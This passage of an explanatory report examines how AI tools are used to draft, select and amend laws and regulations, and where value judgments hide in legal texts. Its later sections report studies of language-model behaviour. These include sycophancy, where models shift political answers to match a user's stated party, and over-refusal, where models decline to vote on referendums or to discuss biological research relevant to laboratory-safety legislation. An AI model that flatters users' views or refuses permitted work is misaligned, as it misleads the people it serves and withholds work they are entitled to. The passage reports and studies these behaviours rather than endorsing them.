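Other official uses are narrower. The Transportation Department uses AI to sort public comments by subject and detect their sentiment, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) excerpts the August 2026 Bloomberg report that describes both uses. Agencies have used software to categorise comments for years, and when a rule draws 100,000 comments, most may otherwise go unread. But three labels leave out much of what people write. A small airline might support a safety rule and ask for an extra year to comply. Its comment would be labelled "supports", and its request, which is about who bears the cost, would be lost unless a person or another system also recorded it.

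McQue reports that the Education Department is experimenting with AI-assisted drafting of regulations, and that the company Vulcan Technologies names it as a customer. Skerry (2026), in *Don't Believe the Hype*, recounts that an advocacy group, the National Student Legal Defense Network, suspected the department of using AI to review and answer public comments, and sued in October 2025 to make it disclose how far it had done so. The evidence supports calling the drafting work a trial, but neither account identifies a regulation that AI drafted.

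Congress has no common system for drafting with AI. Under its rules, staff may use AI to help draft a bill but not to finalise one, and people must do the last review, according to The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT*, which summarised a Washington Post investigation. Most of the staff who spoke to the Post did not know these rules. One said he used Microsoft's Copilot to draft amendments. In the summer of 2026, an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna submitted an amendment to a defence bill with a summary that still contained the words "Claude responded". Those words are weak evidence of who wrote the amendment itself.

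In seven Russian regions, local officials use an AI legal assistant that checks draft decisions against the law and helps them amend municipal charters, according to APN's *Конгресс США столкнулся с наплывом некачественных законодательных документов, сгенерированных искусственным интеллектом*.

### Virginia and Vulcan Technologies

In July 2025 Virginia's governor at the time, Glenn Youngkin, ordered all state agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year. He wanted to reduce regulation by a third. According to McQue, the software is meant to scan regulations and guidance documents and identify ways to streamline them. Vulcan says that its platform brings together federal, state and local laws, regulations and court decisions, and that the same platform can also generate new statutory or regulatory text with citations.

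Virginia's programme is more than a demonstration because an official decision mandates it. A fall in the volume of regulation would still not show how much Vulcan contributed, because agencies ordered to cut a third would cut a good deal without it. The target also does not specify how to make the cuts. An agency could shorten its rulebook by the same amount by merging duplicate sections, deleting guidance that nobody reads, or removing duties that protect people.

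Vulcan's tool is available to campaign groups as well as states. McQue reports that its users include a political action committee in South Carolina, which has talked to the company about analysing and rewriting state regulations to cut red tape. A rival, FiscalNote, sells a platform that tracks bills, predicts whether they will pass and helps draft legislation. FiscalNote claims to have customers in all three branches of the federal government but has not named them.

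### Drafting, selecting and proposing

Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, lists several ways an agency could use AI: to find subjects for new rules or old rules that need revision, to help set a rule's content from patterns in data, and to write preambles and answer comments. The programmes above combine these uses in three main ways.

| | Drafting new text | Selecting rules for repeal | Proposing continuous amendments |
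|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | Transportation Department | SweetREX, Virginia | United Arab Emirates |
| Who picks the subject | An official | The system, using officials' criteria | The system, using data and metrics that officials approve |
| What a reviewer sees | One complete draft | A verdict on each existing rule | The amendments the system proposes |
| What a reviewer may miss | Other drafts the model could have written | Benefits that the criteria leave out | Problems the system never flagged |
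| If nobody objects | The draft goes nowhere until an official adopts it | In HUD's instructions, the deletion stands as the agency's working position | The law stays as it is until someone adopts the amendment |

The danger in drafting is that AI makes a choice nobody requested, like the 30-day deadline in Porto Alegre, but the reviewer at least has the whole text to read. Selecting rules for repeal can have larger effects, even though it needs no new wording and might look more clerical. Deleting a rule moves a loss from the company that had to comply to those the rule protected, and the deletion contains no clause that would alert a reader to that shift.

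Continuous amendment combines the other two uses, since the system both finds the subject and drafts the change. Unlike SweetREX, it could propose more protection as well as less. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects businesses in the UAE to face more frequent rule changes. Frequent revision might keep a law's values open to change, or it might just apply the same metric repeatedly.

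### Choosing what counts as a problem

A hypothetical housing rule requires landlords to fit a carbon monoxide alarm in every flat, which costs them $40 million a year and prevents ten deaths. An AI tool that searches for costs to private enterprise would flag the rule, while one that searches for preventable deaths would instead flag the houses the rule doesn't cover. Both tools could have every fact right and still identify different problems, so a government could not decide which search to run by collecting more data on alarms.

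The US government has also used AI to look for reasons to regulate rather than repeal. In 2016 the Food and Drug Administration used it to analyse reports of harm from medicines and found previously undetected links between certain drugs and bad outcomes. Skerry takes this example from the literature on AI in government. AI tends to find reasons to regulate when it is used to search injury reports and reasons to repeal when it is used to search lists of compliance costs.

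People can make this judgment openly. The U.S. Department of Transportation, for example, uses an official value for preventing a death across its economic analyses, so anyone who thinks the figure is too low can say so. People also chose DOGE's criteria, which followed the policy of an elected president. To that extent, SweetREX's bias towards cutting costs was requested.

But the criteria were too vague to decide individual cases. HUD's instructions were aimed at removing provisions that might represent "potential overreach" or impose "unnecessary burdens" beyond what Congress had legislated. Someone has to decide whether the alarm in the example is an unnecessary burden, and the tool would have made a first judgment of this kind on every HUD regulation. The documents also cited *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which courts must reach their own view of whether an agency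 has exceeded its powers. The former Labor Department official's opinion, which was not based on a test, was that a language model could not make reasoned judgments on such an open standard. Newer models might do better at the legal part, but better legal reasoning would still not settle how heavy a burden has to be before it is unnecessary.

The metrics in the UAE's plan also involve contested value judgments. According to Al Bayan, Al Hammadi said that governments should judge legislation by its effect on people's quality of life and should consider the interests of future generations. These aims can conflict, and a system that monitors laws in real time will detect some effects much sooner than others. If a building inspection delays permits by four days, the delay appears in this month's data, but a collapse that the inspection prevents in thirty years does not. Unless someone gives that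 distant benefit a weight, the system will keep identifying inspections as the problem. Comparing the country's law with international norms also involves a value judgment, because it treats a difference from other countries as a possible defect when it might be a deliberate policy.

Even if humans make the final decision, they can review only the amendments the system proposes, so their review won't catch its failure to propose a good one. Human agencies also overlook needed changes. They hear more from companies with lobbyists than from tenants, and a system that read every court judgment and complaint might identify people whom officials now overlook. Skerry doubts that agencies need such help, since in her view they already know which rules are missing but face corporate and political opposition. If she is right, a list of neglected problems would change little in Washington, whereas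 a list of rules to delete would meet much less resistance from an administration that wants to delete them.

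## Where value judgments sit in a legal text

The 30-day deadline in Porto Alegre is a value judgment expressed as a number, and the "unnecessary burdens" in HUD's instructions include one expressed as an adjective. A legal text can contain such judgments in several other places, some much easier to overlook than a deadline.

### The parts of a law and who gains from them

Suppose a city wants a short law that makes landlords repair broken heating. The table gives two invented wordings for each part of the law, and a sensible councillor could defend either one.

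| Part | One wording | Another wording | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Tenant" means a person named on the lease | "Tenant" means anyone living there with the landlord's knowledge | First: landlords. Second: partners and lodgers |
| Scope | Buildings with five or more flats | All rented homes | First: small landlords. Second: their tenants |
| Default | The lease renews unless the tenant ends it | The lease ends unless both sides renew it | First: tenants who want to stay. Second: landlords who want to re-let |
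| Numerical threshold | Repair within 3 days | Repair within 14 days | First: tenants. Second: landlords |
| Burden of proof | Landlord must prove that the tenant broke the heating | Tenant must prove that they did not | First: tenants. Second: landlords |
| Exception | None | No duty while the tenant owes rent | First: tenants in arrears. Second: landlords they owe |
| Balancing test | Repairs that are "reasonable" given their cost | Repairs that are "reasonable" given the tenant's health | First: owners of old buildings. Second: frail tenants |
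| Remedy | Tenant may sue for a refund of rent | City may fine the landlord | First: tenants able to sue. Second: tenants afraid to, though the city keeps the money |
| Statement of purpose | To make every rented home fit to live in | To balance decent homes with an adequate supply of them | First: tenants in doubtful cases. Second: landlords in doubtful cases |

Definitions and scope come first in a legal text, and they determine whom the other provisions apply to. A three-day deadline doesn't help a lodger in a four-flat building if the law covers only larger buildings, or only people named on the lease. A councillor could win a long argument about the deadline without noticing that the law excludes the lodger.

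Burdens of proof matter most when evidence is thin. If 100 boilers fail in a winter and the evidence shows the cause in 60 cases, the burden of proof decides the other 40, all in favour of the same side. The statement of purpose is usually the weakest part because it creates no duties, but an official or judge may turn to it when unsure what another clause means.

The form of payment also belongs on the list when a law hands out money. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports that Wade Ballou, the former head of that office, expects AI to miss the differences between giving money as a grant and giving it through a tax credit, deduction or exclusion. He called these differences nuances, but they also determine who gets the money. A $1,000 deduction saves $370 for someone who pays 37 per cent tax on their last dollar of income, and $120 for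 someone who pays 12 per cent. A $1,000 credit saves each of them $1,000 if they owe at least that much tax. A grant can also reach people who owe no tax.

Human drafters used to reveal such choices by asking about them. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the main drafter of US tax bills for much of the postwar period, questioned congressional staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives before writing the text. Members could discuss a tax bill as a set of concepts before any statutory language existed. The House tax committee ended that practice in the mid-1990s, when it began to require actual text before its drafting sessions. Writing the text before settling the policy therefore predates AI drafting by about thirty years, although language models make it much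 easier.

### Whether Washington, DC is a state

In August 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using ChatGPT and Claude to write bills, and that the House drafting office was struggling to repair them. One fault, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, is that the drafts sometimes define "State" as the 50 states only, which would exclude Washington, DC and tribal nations from federal programmes. The example came from one person who works with the office, and The Next Web adds that no bill voted on by either chamber has turned out to be written entirely by AI. The example is therefore evidence about drafts that reach the office, but weak evidence about enacted law.

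Politico's sources treated the definition as a mistake, but whether it is one depends on what the sponsor wanted. Suppose a member of Congress asks a model for a bill that gives states money to repair bridges, and the model writes "State means each of the 50 States".

- If she meant to include DC, the definition is a drafting error, and adding "and the District of Columbia" fixes it.
- If she wanted to pay only the 50 states, it is a value judgment, and she made it herself.
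- If she never thought about DC, the draft contains an unrequested choice.

The wording is the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell an error from a judgment by reading the bill. The third case may also be getting more common, since, according to Engadget, staff who use AI to draft are no longer forced to "learn the issue as deeply".

The CARES Act of March 2020, which predates ChatGPT, shows how hard it can be to establish intent even when people wrote every word of a law. The Act distributed $150 billion of coronavirus relief. Its definition of "State", now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, includes DC and five territories. But the payment clause guarantees at least $1.25 billion only to a state "that is 1 of the 50 States". DC instead shared a $3 billion reserve with the territories, divided by population. A reviewer who checked only the definition would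 have concluded that the law treated DC as a state.

On the day the Senate was due to vote, Eleanor Holmes Norton, DC's non-voting delegate in the House, said she believed the wording was "an oversight" but allowed that it might not be, according to her office's *Norton Calls for Critical Fix to Senate Coronavirus Bill* (2020). President Trump then told the city's mayor that "we'll get it done", according to Daily Inter Lake's *DC officials*. In July, *Norton Holds Press Conference with Hoyer, Carper, and Van Hollen* (2020), also from Norton's office, described the same wording as deliberate and attributed it to the insistence of Senate Republicans and the White House. Norton was an interested party, and the Republicans may have remembered it differently. But if DC's own delegate couldn't at first tell whether the wording was an oversight or a policy, a committee clerk working from a model's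 draft has little chance of telling.

DC received $495 million, $755 million less than the $1.25 billion minimum for each state. Nearly all the argument was about DC's status, but the gap came from the minimum. Dividing the 50 states' $139 billion by population alone would have given DC, with roughly 700,000 residents, about $300 million, less than it actually got. The minimum favours places with few people, but it didn't extend to DC. The clause therefore contained the value judgments that small states deserve extra money and that DC shouldn't be treated as one of them.

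There are arguments on both sides of the second judgment. Norton's office pointed out that DC has more people than two of the states, that its residents pay more federal tax per person than those of any state, and that Congress almost always treats it as a state when distributing money. On the other side, DC is not a state under the Constitution, and Congress can always fund it separately. A new Congress did something similar in March 2021, when it grouped DC with the 50 states in the next relief fund and, according to the U.S. Code, added a payment equal to $1.25 billion minus what DC had received the first time.

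Tribal nations need a different fix from a corrected definition of "State". The CARES Act covered them through a separate term, "Tribal government", and a separate $8 billion. In July 2025, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–6* (Norton, 2025) proposed defining "State" in another House text to cover DC and every territory and possession, but it didn't mention tribes. A sponsor who wants to include tribes in a programme may have to create a share for them and decide how large it should be, which is a new policy decision rather than a correction to the definition.

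### A number that decides the result

A value judgment can also decide a case without appearing in the law at all. Suppose a statute lets an agency adopt a safety rule only if the benefits exceed the costs. The agency is considering a rule that costs $200 million now and yields $1 billion of benefits in 50 years, with both sums adjusted for inflation. To compare them, economists convert the later sum into its present value:

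present value = B / (1 + r)^t

Here B is the benefit, t is the number of years until it arrives, and r is the discount rate, which sets how much less a benefit counts for each year of delay. At 2 per cent, 1.02 to the power of 50 is about 2.69, so a $1 billion benefit 50 years away counts as about $372 million today.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1 billion in 50 years | Less the $200 million cost | Does the rule pass? |
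|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $372 million | +$172 million | Yes |
| 3% | $228 million | +$28 million | Yes, narrowly |
| 7% | $34 million | –$166 million | No |

The rule breaks even at about 3.27 per cent. Two officials could agree on every fact about the rule, including how many people it protects and when, and still reach opposite decisions.

Part of the case for discounting is fairly uncontroversial. If people in 50 years are richer, an extra dollar will do less for them than it does for someone now. Economists often write the discount rate, r, as δ + ηg, a formula named after Frank Ramsey. Here g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The disputed term is δ, a discount for lateness as such, which would apply even if future people were no richer than we are. With growth of 2 per cent and η equal to 1, raising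 δ from zero to 1 per cent raises the discount rate from 2 to 3 per cent and cuts the present value of the example's benefits by $144 million.

Ramsey thought in 1928 that δ should be zero and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". On his view, a death in 2076 is as bad as a death today. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, one death now outweighs 29 deaths 50 years from now if the agency gives each death the same money value in the year it happens. Defenders of a positive δ reply that people do prefer benefits sooner, and that a democratic government should respect this. They also argue that there are so many future people that counting each as much as someone alive today might require the present generation to give up most of what it has.

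A separate argument for high rates is that the money could be invested elsewhere. If it earned 7 per cent a year, the $200 million would grow to about $5.9 billion in 50 years, which future people would surely prefer to the rule's $1 billion. This argument is strong if someone actually invests the money and passes on the proceeds, but usually no law requires that. A company that avoids the $200 million cost may pay the money out to its shareholders, who may spend it.

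The US government has mostly taken its discount rates from markets. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' analyses, sets them out in Circular A-4, its instructions on regulations. The 2003 version used 7 per cent for effects on investment and 3 per cent for effects on consumption, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, which is sharply critical of the Trump administration. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a default of 2 per cent. OMB (2023) calculated this by taking the average yield on 10-year government bonds over 30 years, 1.7 per cent after inflation, and adding 0.3 per cent to switch to another measure of inflation.

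The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that this was almost the same method as in 2003, with newer numbers. So the weight of a benefit in 50 years rose by more than 60 per cent because interest rates had fallen, not because officials cared more about the future. Bond yields are facts, but using them to weigh the interests of people who aren't yet born is a value judgment, because those people don't buy bonds and so have no effect on the yields.

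The 2 per cent rate applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 until February 2025, when OMB rescinded the new circular and brought back the 2003 one, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts. An agency that proposed the example rule in June 2024 would have reported a gain of $172 million. An agency proposing it under the 2003 circular would report a small gain at 3 per cent and a large loss at 7, and an official would have to decide which result to act on. The 2003 circular also lets agencies add a test at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations.

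Other federal decisions use different discount rates. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) sets a rate of 3.25 per cent for federal water projects this fiscal year. At that rate, the example rule's benefits would exceed its costs by about $2 million.

If a statute specifies "a discount rate of 3 per cent", that rate stays until the legislature amends it. If it only requires benefits to exceed costs, the choice of rate falls to the White House, which changed it twice in about fifteen months. A third option, "the discount rate published by OMB", is ambiguous because OMB publishes several. In March, OMB (2026) issued a set of rates for decisions such as whether to lease or buy, and warned that they do not apply to regulatory analysis. A model asked for a bill with a cost-benefit test could plausibly use any of these three wordings, and a sponsor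 who isn't an economist might not notice which one she got.

### Precise words and open-textured words

A statute that omits the discount rate or uses a word like "reasonable" leaves a choice to someone else. Lawyers, following the philosopher H. L. A. Hart, call such words open-textured because their meaning is clear enough in ordinary cases but unsettled in borderline ones.

Suppose a law requires employers to give workers either "14 days' notice" or "reasonable notice" before changing their shifts. A restaurant texts a waiter on Wednesday to cancel his Friday shift, which costs him $90. If the law says "14 days' notice", he and the restaurant both know at once that it broke the law. If it says "reasonable notice", he would have to persuade a court that two days was too short, and he won't do that for $90. In practice, the restaurant then decides how much notice is reasonable, even though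 the legislature thought it was leaving that decision to the courts.

Now suppose the restaurant cancelled the shift because a storm had closed every road in town. A rule requiring "reasonable notice" allows for this. A rule requiring "14 days' notice" makes the restaurant liable for something it couldn't have foreseen, unless the drafter wrote an exception for storms. A drafter who uses precise words settles the question before anyone has seen the hard cases. Open-textured words leave the decision to someone who has the facts, but that person decides after the waiter has lost his shift, and may be a judge, an inspector or the waiter's manager instead of an elected legislator.

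A language model that tended to use precise wording would therefore put more unrequested choices into its drafts, but they would be easy to see. A sponsor who reads "14 days" can ask why it isn't seven. The risk is that an exact number looks as if somebody had researched it. A model that tended to use open-textured wording would put in fewer visible choices, and a sponsor would have much less to object to, since hardly anyone is against reasonable notice. But its drafts would still contain a choice about who decides what is reasonable. Across a thousand bills, that tendency would move a good deal of power from legislatures to courts, agencies and whoever is in charge when the law is applied.

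Legislators often choose vague words on purpose. If half a committee wants 21 days' notice and the other half wants two, "reasonable" may be the only word both halves will vote for. A model that replaced it with "14 days" would undo their compromise. But if a model put "reasonable" in a first draft without asking the committee, it would postpone a question the members might have been willing to answer.

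A single draft can also mix exact and open-ended wording, which affects who benefits. ChatGPT set an exact deadline for Porto Alegre's water department but required households to take "adequate" security measures, so only the department can know in advance what it must do to comply.

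## Which values language models bring to a draft

When a sponsor leaves a deadline or definition open, the model fills it in, so it matters whether models tend to fill such gaps in the same direction. Researchers have mostly studied this with questionnaires, votes and hypothetical choices. An experiment from April 2026 comes closer to actual drafting because its models wrote legal provisions from start to finish, though for a fictional country.

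### Forty constitutions for AI agents

Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had six language models draft constitutions for AI agents living in a virtual world. The models were asked to include negative rights (freedoms from interference), positive rights (claims to be given something), protections for vulnerable groups, obligations and red lines. In each session, a single model played every part: an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian, a digital rights expert and a neutral secretary. Half the sessions added an authoritarian, the "Hegemon", and half opened the virtual world to humans. The debaters each proposed articles, commented on the pooled, anonymised proposals and made a final argument. The secretary then drafted the constitution, and the debaters voted on each clause. The forty sessions produced 627 clauses.

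All 40 drafts prohibited "digital slavery", and most protected agents from arbitrary termination, guaranteed them a minimum of computing power and gave vulnerable agents special protection. The brief required protections for vulnerable groups, which explains part of this agreement, but it included nothing about computing power. A guaranteed minimum of computing power is a kind of welfare right, which a human libertarian might well have opposed, yet the shared provisions drew almost no opposing votes except from the Hegemon.

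Beyond the shared provisions, the constitutions differed greatly depending on the model. Agents' freedom of thought and expression took up 50 per cent of the clauses written by GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but 12 per cent of those written by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Red lines and harm took up about 20 per cent of the clauses from DeepSeek and Gemini, and roughly 8 per cent of those from Mistral and GLM. The GLM figures come from only four sessions, and when the two researchers independently sorted a sample of 100 clauses by theme, they agreed on 64. Sorting errors probably can't explain a gap as wide as 50 to 12. But the percentages measure emphasis, and two constitutions that give a subject very different amounts of space can still agree on who should win a dispute about it.

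The order of speaking may have mattered too. The digital rights expert went first in every session because the software loaded the personas alphabetically by file name. About half of the final material closely resembled an opening proposal, and the expert supplied 36 per cent of the traceable clauses, against around 15 per cent for each of the other regular debaters. Ricaud and Galushko attribute this to the order. But the expert could also consult four reference documents, and since it always went first, the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. The Hegemon also had reference documents but contributed no more than the others, even after adjusting for its absence from half the sessions, which slightly favours speaking order as the explanation.

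Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, randomised the speaking order in 5,947 simulated debates about how to divide a budget and found the opposite effect, with later speakers having more influence on the result. Their system kept redrafting the policy during the debate, which may have favoured the latest arguments. Ricaud and Galushko's debaters instead commented on a pool of proposals with the expert's at the top, and the secretary drafted only once, from a summary of those comments and the final arguments. A legislature using either system would have to know about the speaking order, a setting few members would think to ask about.

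Humans appeared in only 13 of the 40 constitutions. Nine of these were among the 20 written for a world that humans could enter, and four were among the 20 written for a world they couldn't. The brief never listed humans among those with rights, so their absence suggests that a party the instruction omits will often be missing from the draft, as tenants were from ChatGPT's draft for Porto Alegre. The absence of humans is hardly a sign of hostility towards them.

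### Clauses without an institution behind them

Ricaud and Galushko use the term "hollowing" for a clause that borrows the language of a legal doctrine but omits the institution that makes the doctrine work. Their clearest example is termination, the permanent ending of an agent. It was covered by 86 clauses in 38 of the 40 sessions. Only 18 of those clauses state who may end an agent, and 27 require "due process", "adjudication" or something similar without naming an adjudicator. About two fifths contain no test beyond the word "arbitrary", and only 17 include any concrete procedural step. Remedies such as reinstatement or compensation appear in only 10 sessions.

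This criticism is weaker than it first appears. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution also forbids taking a person's life without due process of law and doesn't name a judge. It works because another part of the Constitution sets up courts and because judges have spent two centuries deciding what the phrase requires. The models had no courts or past rulings to rely on, and their brief covered rights and duties, not courts. The secretary was also told to compress everything into two to four articles of three to five points each, which left little room for procedure. Ricaud and Galushko accept that the format may have discouraged detail.

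A hollow clause in an ordinary statute would have the same effect as an open-textured word. For example, a bill that let a housing department evict tenants "after a fair process" would in practice let the department design the process.

The experiment has other limits. Its imaginary country had no laws for a draft to fit into and no lobbyists or angry residents. The role-play sometimes failed. The Hegemons played by Mistral and by a model called Elephant Alpha voted for every clause, although their role was to oppose the rest. Most of the models were small or no longer new. Above all, no group of people worked from the same brief, so the results can't show whether human drafters would have been less hollow, more varied or more mindful of those left out.

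### Political slant on real proposals

Questionnaires usually place language models left of centre. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, reproduced that result in Switzerland but found that it didn't carry over to concrete legislation. He gave 66 models a survey that 184 members of the lower house of parliament had also answered, and all of them scored in a narrow band left of the parliamentary average. He then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. One refused almost every question in the main test, which left eight.

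The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, on the survey, but agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more on the referendums. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on only eight, and each rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler favors the explanation that models become more cautious when a proposal comes with concrete trade-offs. Swiss left-wing parties back change more often, so caution looks like a move to the right. In a draft, such caution might appear as a narrow scope or a long transition period. But Barmettler tested votes, and a model that would vote against a bill may still write it competently.

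Comments on proposed regulations are closer to drafting, since a good comment explains what the text should say instead. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million public comments on American federal rules from 2016 to 2026. They asked models how proposed rules should change and compared the answers with what people had written. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' points matched a human comment. A low match isn't necessarily a fault, since a model could notice something people missed, but the models' points were also more general and included fewer citations and less personal experience than the human comments.

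Most models agreed most with comments from government bodies, matching up to 68 per cent of their claims, and least with comments from labour unions, matching as few as 26 per cent. Telling a model to adopt a persona didn't remove the skew. This doesn't fit easily with a simple leftward lean, which should have brought the models closer to the unions. The skew could affect the final text of rules, because agencies copy from comments. Spangher and colleagues linked some comments to provisions that agencies had newly added, and found that the agencies had adopted the wording of 26 per cent of those comments.

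Missing knowledge may be a bigger problem than slant in some of this work. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the content of 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked for the official statement of reasons. Across 450 attempts, the three best models scored above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the real statement, as judged by another language model. They did well on standard tasks such as putting an EU directive into national law. When a bill had an unusual political background, all six models produced plausible reasons with no basis in fact. ChatGPT's justification for the Porto Alegre ordinance similarly read smoothly but conflicted with the case law. Fifteen bills is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because a model's training data includes thousands of directives and perhaps nothing about why one Romanian senator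 wanted a particular amendment.

### The value of a life

Many laws trade lives against money, or some people's interests against others'. Researchers can infer how a model would make such trades by giving it a large number of choices between two outcomes. They then fit a utility μ and a noise level σ to each outcome, so that

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the model chooses A nearly every time, the utility of A must be well above that of B. With "no change" set at zero, the ratio of two utilities serves as a rough exchange rate. Using a version of this method, *Utility Engineering* (2025) reported that the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied a lower value for lives in the United States than in China, and a lower value for lives in China than in Pakistan.

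Such rates depend heavily on the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) put the same choices to five models as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, and also with no task, collecting more than 1.2 million choices. The broad order of outcomes stayed stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and the rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Wording mattered much less than the task in a related test, in which one model compared countries. Changing the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of cases, and paraphrasing the question did so in 10 per cent.

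A factor of 1.89 can decide whether a rule passes. Suppose a safety rule costs $60 million and saves five lives. The rule fails if each life is valued at $10 million, because the benefits total $50 million, but it passes at $18.9 million per life, which brings the benefits to $94.5 million. Trhlik and colleagues did not test legal texts, and a competent agency would use its official figure for a prevented death. But many clauses have no official figure, such as those that set the size of a fine or the age at which a protection ends.

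The way a problem is described can also affect a model's advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compared the advice models gave when a question presented the same odds as a possible gain or as a possible loss. The amount of risk the models advised shifted by an average of 0.363 on the paper's scale, both with fixed templates and with conversational rewordings. A sponsor who writes that a measure would save 90 of 100 jobs might therefore get a different clause from one who writes that it would eliminate 10 of the 100.

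Some tradeoffs concern who gets help first. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), models ranked homeless people for assistance, and their rankings had little or even negative correlation with official scoring systems. The rankings also predicted poorly who received services. The official scores contain value judgments too, so disagreeing with them isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, a city that asked a model to draft a priority rule could get an order quite unlike the one its caseworkers use, and it would have to notice the difference to be able to defend the new order.

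### How similar the models' answers are

A lean matters more if every model shares it, because models would then fill gaps the same way for sponsors in many legislatures. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended questions to more than 70 models and found that their answers were strikingly similar and sometimes shared whole phrases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same pattern in other languages.

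Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the original comparison was too easy because it compared the similarity of answers to the same question with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a cake recipe, whoever writes them. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but asking for variety in the prompt reliably produced more varied answers. They leave open whether the effect is real.

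On the measure used in Barmettler's survey, the leading models from 19 families agreed with one another 92.3 per cent of the time, while Swiss politicians agreed with members of their own party 88.6 per cent of the time. Models from different companies and countries were slightly more alike than party colleagues, at least when they had to pick one of four answers.

Forced answers probably exaggerate how similar two drafts would be. Ricaud and Galushko's models agreed on a core of familiar protections but differed considerably in their remaining clauses. When reporters reran Rosário's prompt, the output again included the ban on charging owners but not the 30-day deadline. Models may agree most on whether to include a well-known protection and least on its details, but there is very little evidence about the details.

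### Three sources of a model's leaning

Existing law is one source of the values that models bring to a draft. Calo told McQue that because models learn from past statutes, lawmakers who use them to save time may end up conforming to past practice. In Ricaud and Galushko's constitutions, for example, Mistral reproduced the definition of consent in the EU's data protection law almost word for word. Human constitutions offer no precedent for self-modification, but 41 of 49 clauses made it a right, apparently because the models treated it as a form of learning. No session distinguished between an agent that learns French and one that rewrites its own goals, though the two raise very different problems.

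*Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (2025), a small study, offers contrary evidence. It compared models' proposals on Chinese social security with those in ten papers by human researchers. It rated DeepSeek-R1 more innovative than the humans and claimed that models escape habits of thought that limit people. Its evidence was that DeepSeek proposed complex reforms with numerical targets, phased timetables and coordination among several departments. Those are standard features of policy documents, so a model could produce them by imitation. Calo's point also allows for some novelty, because a clause that is conventional in Denmark may be new in Ohio. A model is less likely to supply a solution that no legislature has tried.

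The second source is the training that follows, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer or that fit written principles. Barmettler considers this the leading explanation for the leftward lean on questionnaires. Earlier studies found models near the political centre before this stage and further left after it. He also thinks the original training text is a less likely cause because Chinese and Western models gave similar answers to his German-language survey. That argument isn't decisive, since the companies may have trained on much of the same text. Trhlik and colleagues suspect that the original text explains their own results, because school essays and Reddit posts come from writers with different values.

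Developers' norms are easiest to see when a model refuses. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to vote on 98 per cent of the Swiss referendums when given only a short German summary, but on 13 per cent when given the full booklet. Anthis and colleagues lost 53 of their 6,000 planned debates because models would not discuss biological research. A legislator who wants a bill on laboratory safety might meet the same refusal.

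The third source is sycophancy, which *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines as a tendency to align with a user's stated or implied views instead of giving a neutral or objective answer. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, measured it in 30,990 responses from six models. On 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 per cent of questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the user first identified as a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent when the user identified as a progressive Democrat.

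The models' answers shifted eight times as far to the right as to the left on Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure. The researchers attribute this to the answers starting near the left-hand end, with little room to move further left, rather than to a bias towards pleasing conservatives. The models also seemed to treat users as left-leaning by default. When asked which answer an unidentified user wanted, they chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. The study used questionnaire items and models that are now about a year old or more, so the size of the effect in drafting is unknown.

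The three sources can push a draft in different directions. Suppose a councillor says she speaks for small landlords and asks for an ordinance on tenants who fall behind with rent. Existing laws might lead the model to include a notice period and a hearing. Training that rewards avoiding harm might lead it to add an exemption for families with young children. A tendency to agree with the councillor would push it towards a short notice period and no exemption. If the draft comes back with 14 days' notice and the exemption, she can't tell from the text whether the exemption is common in such laws, reflects the developer's norms or was simply a likely continuation.

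How much a prompt changes the values a model expresses seems to vary. In Törnberg and Schimmel's test, one sentence about the user's political party changed most answers. But a full role description did not make Mistral behave like an authoritarian when it played the Hegemon, and even its opening proposals resembled the other participants'.

### Whether a model that follows its user adds values

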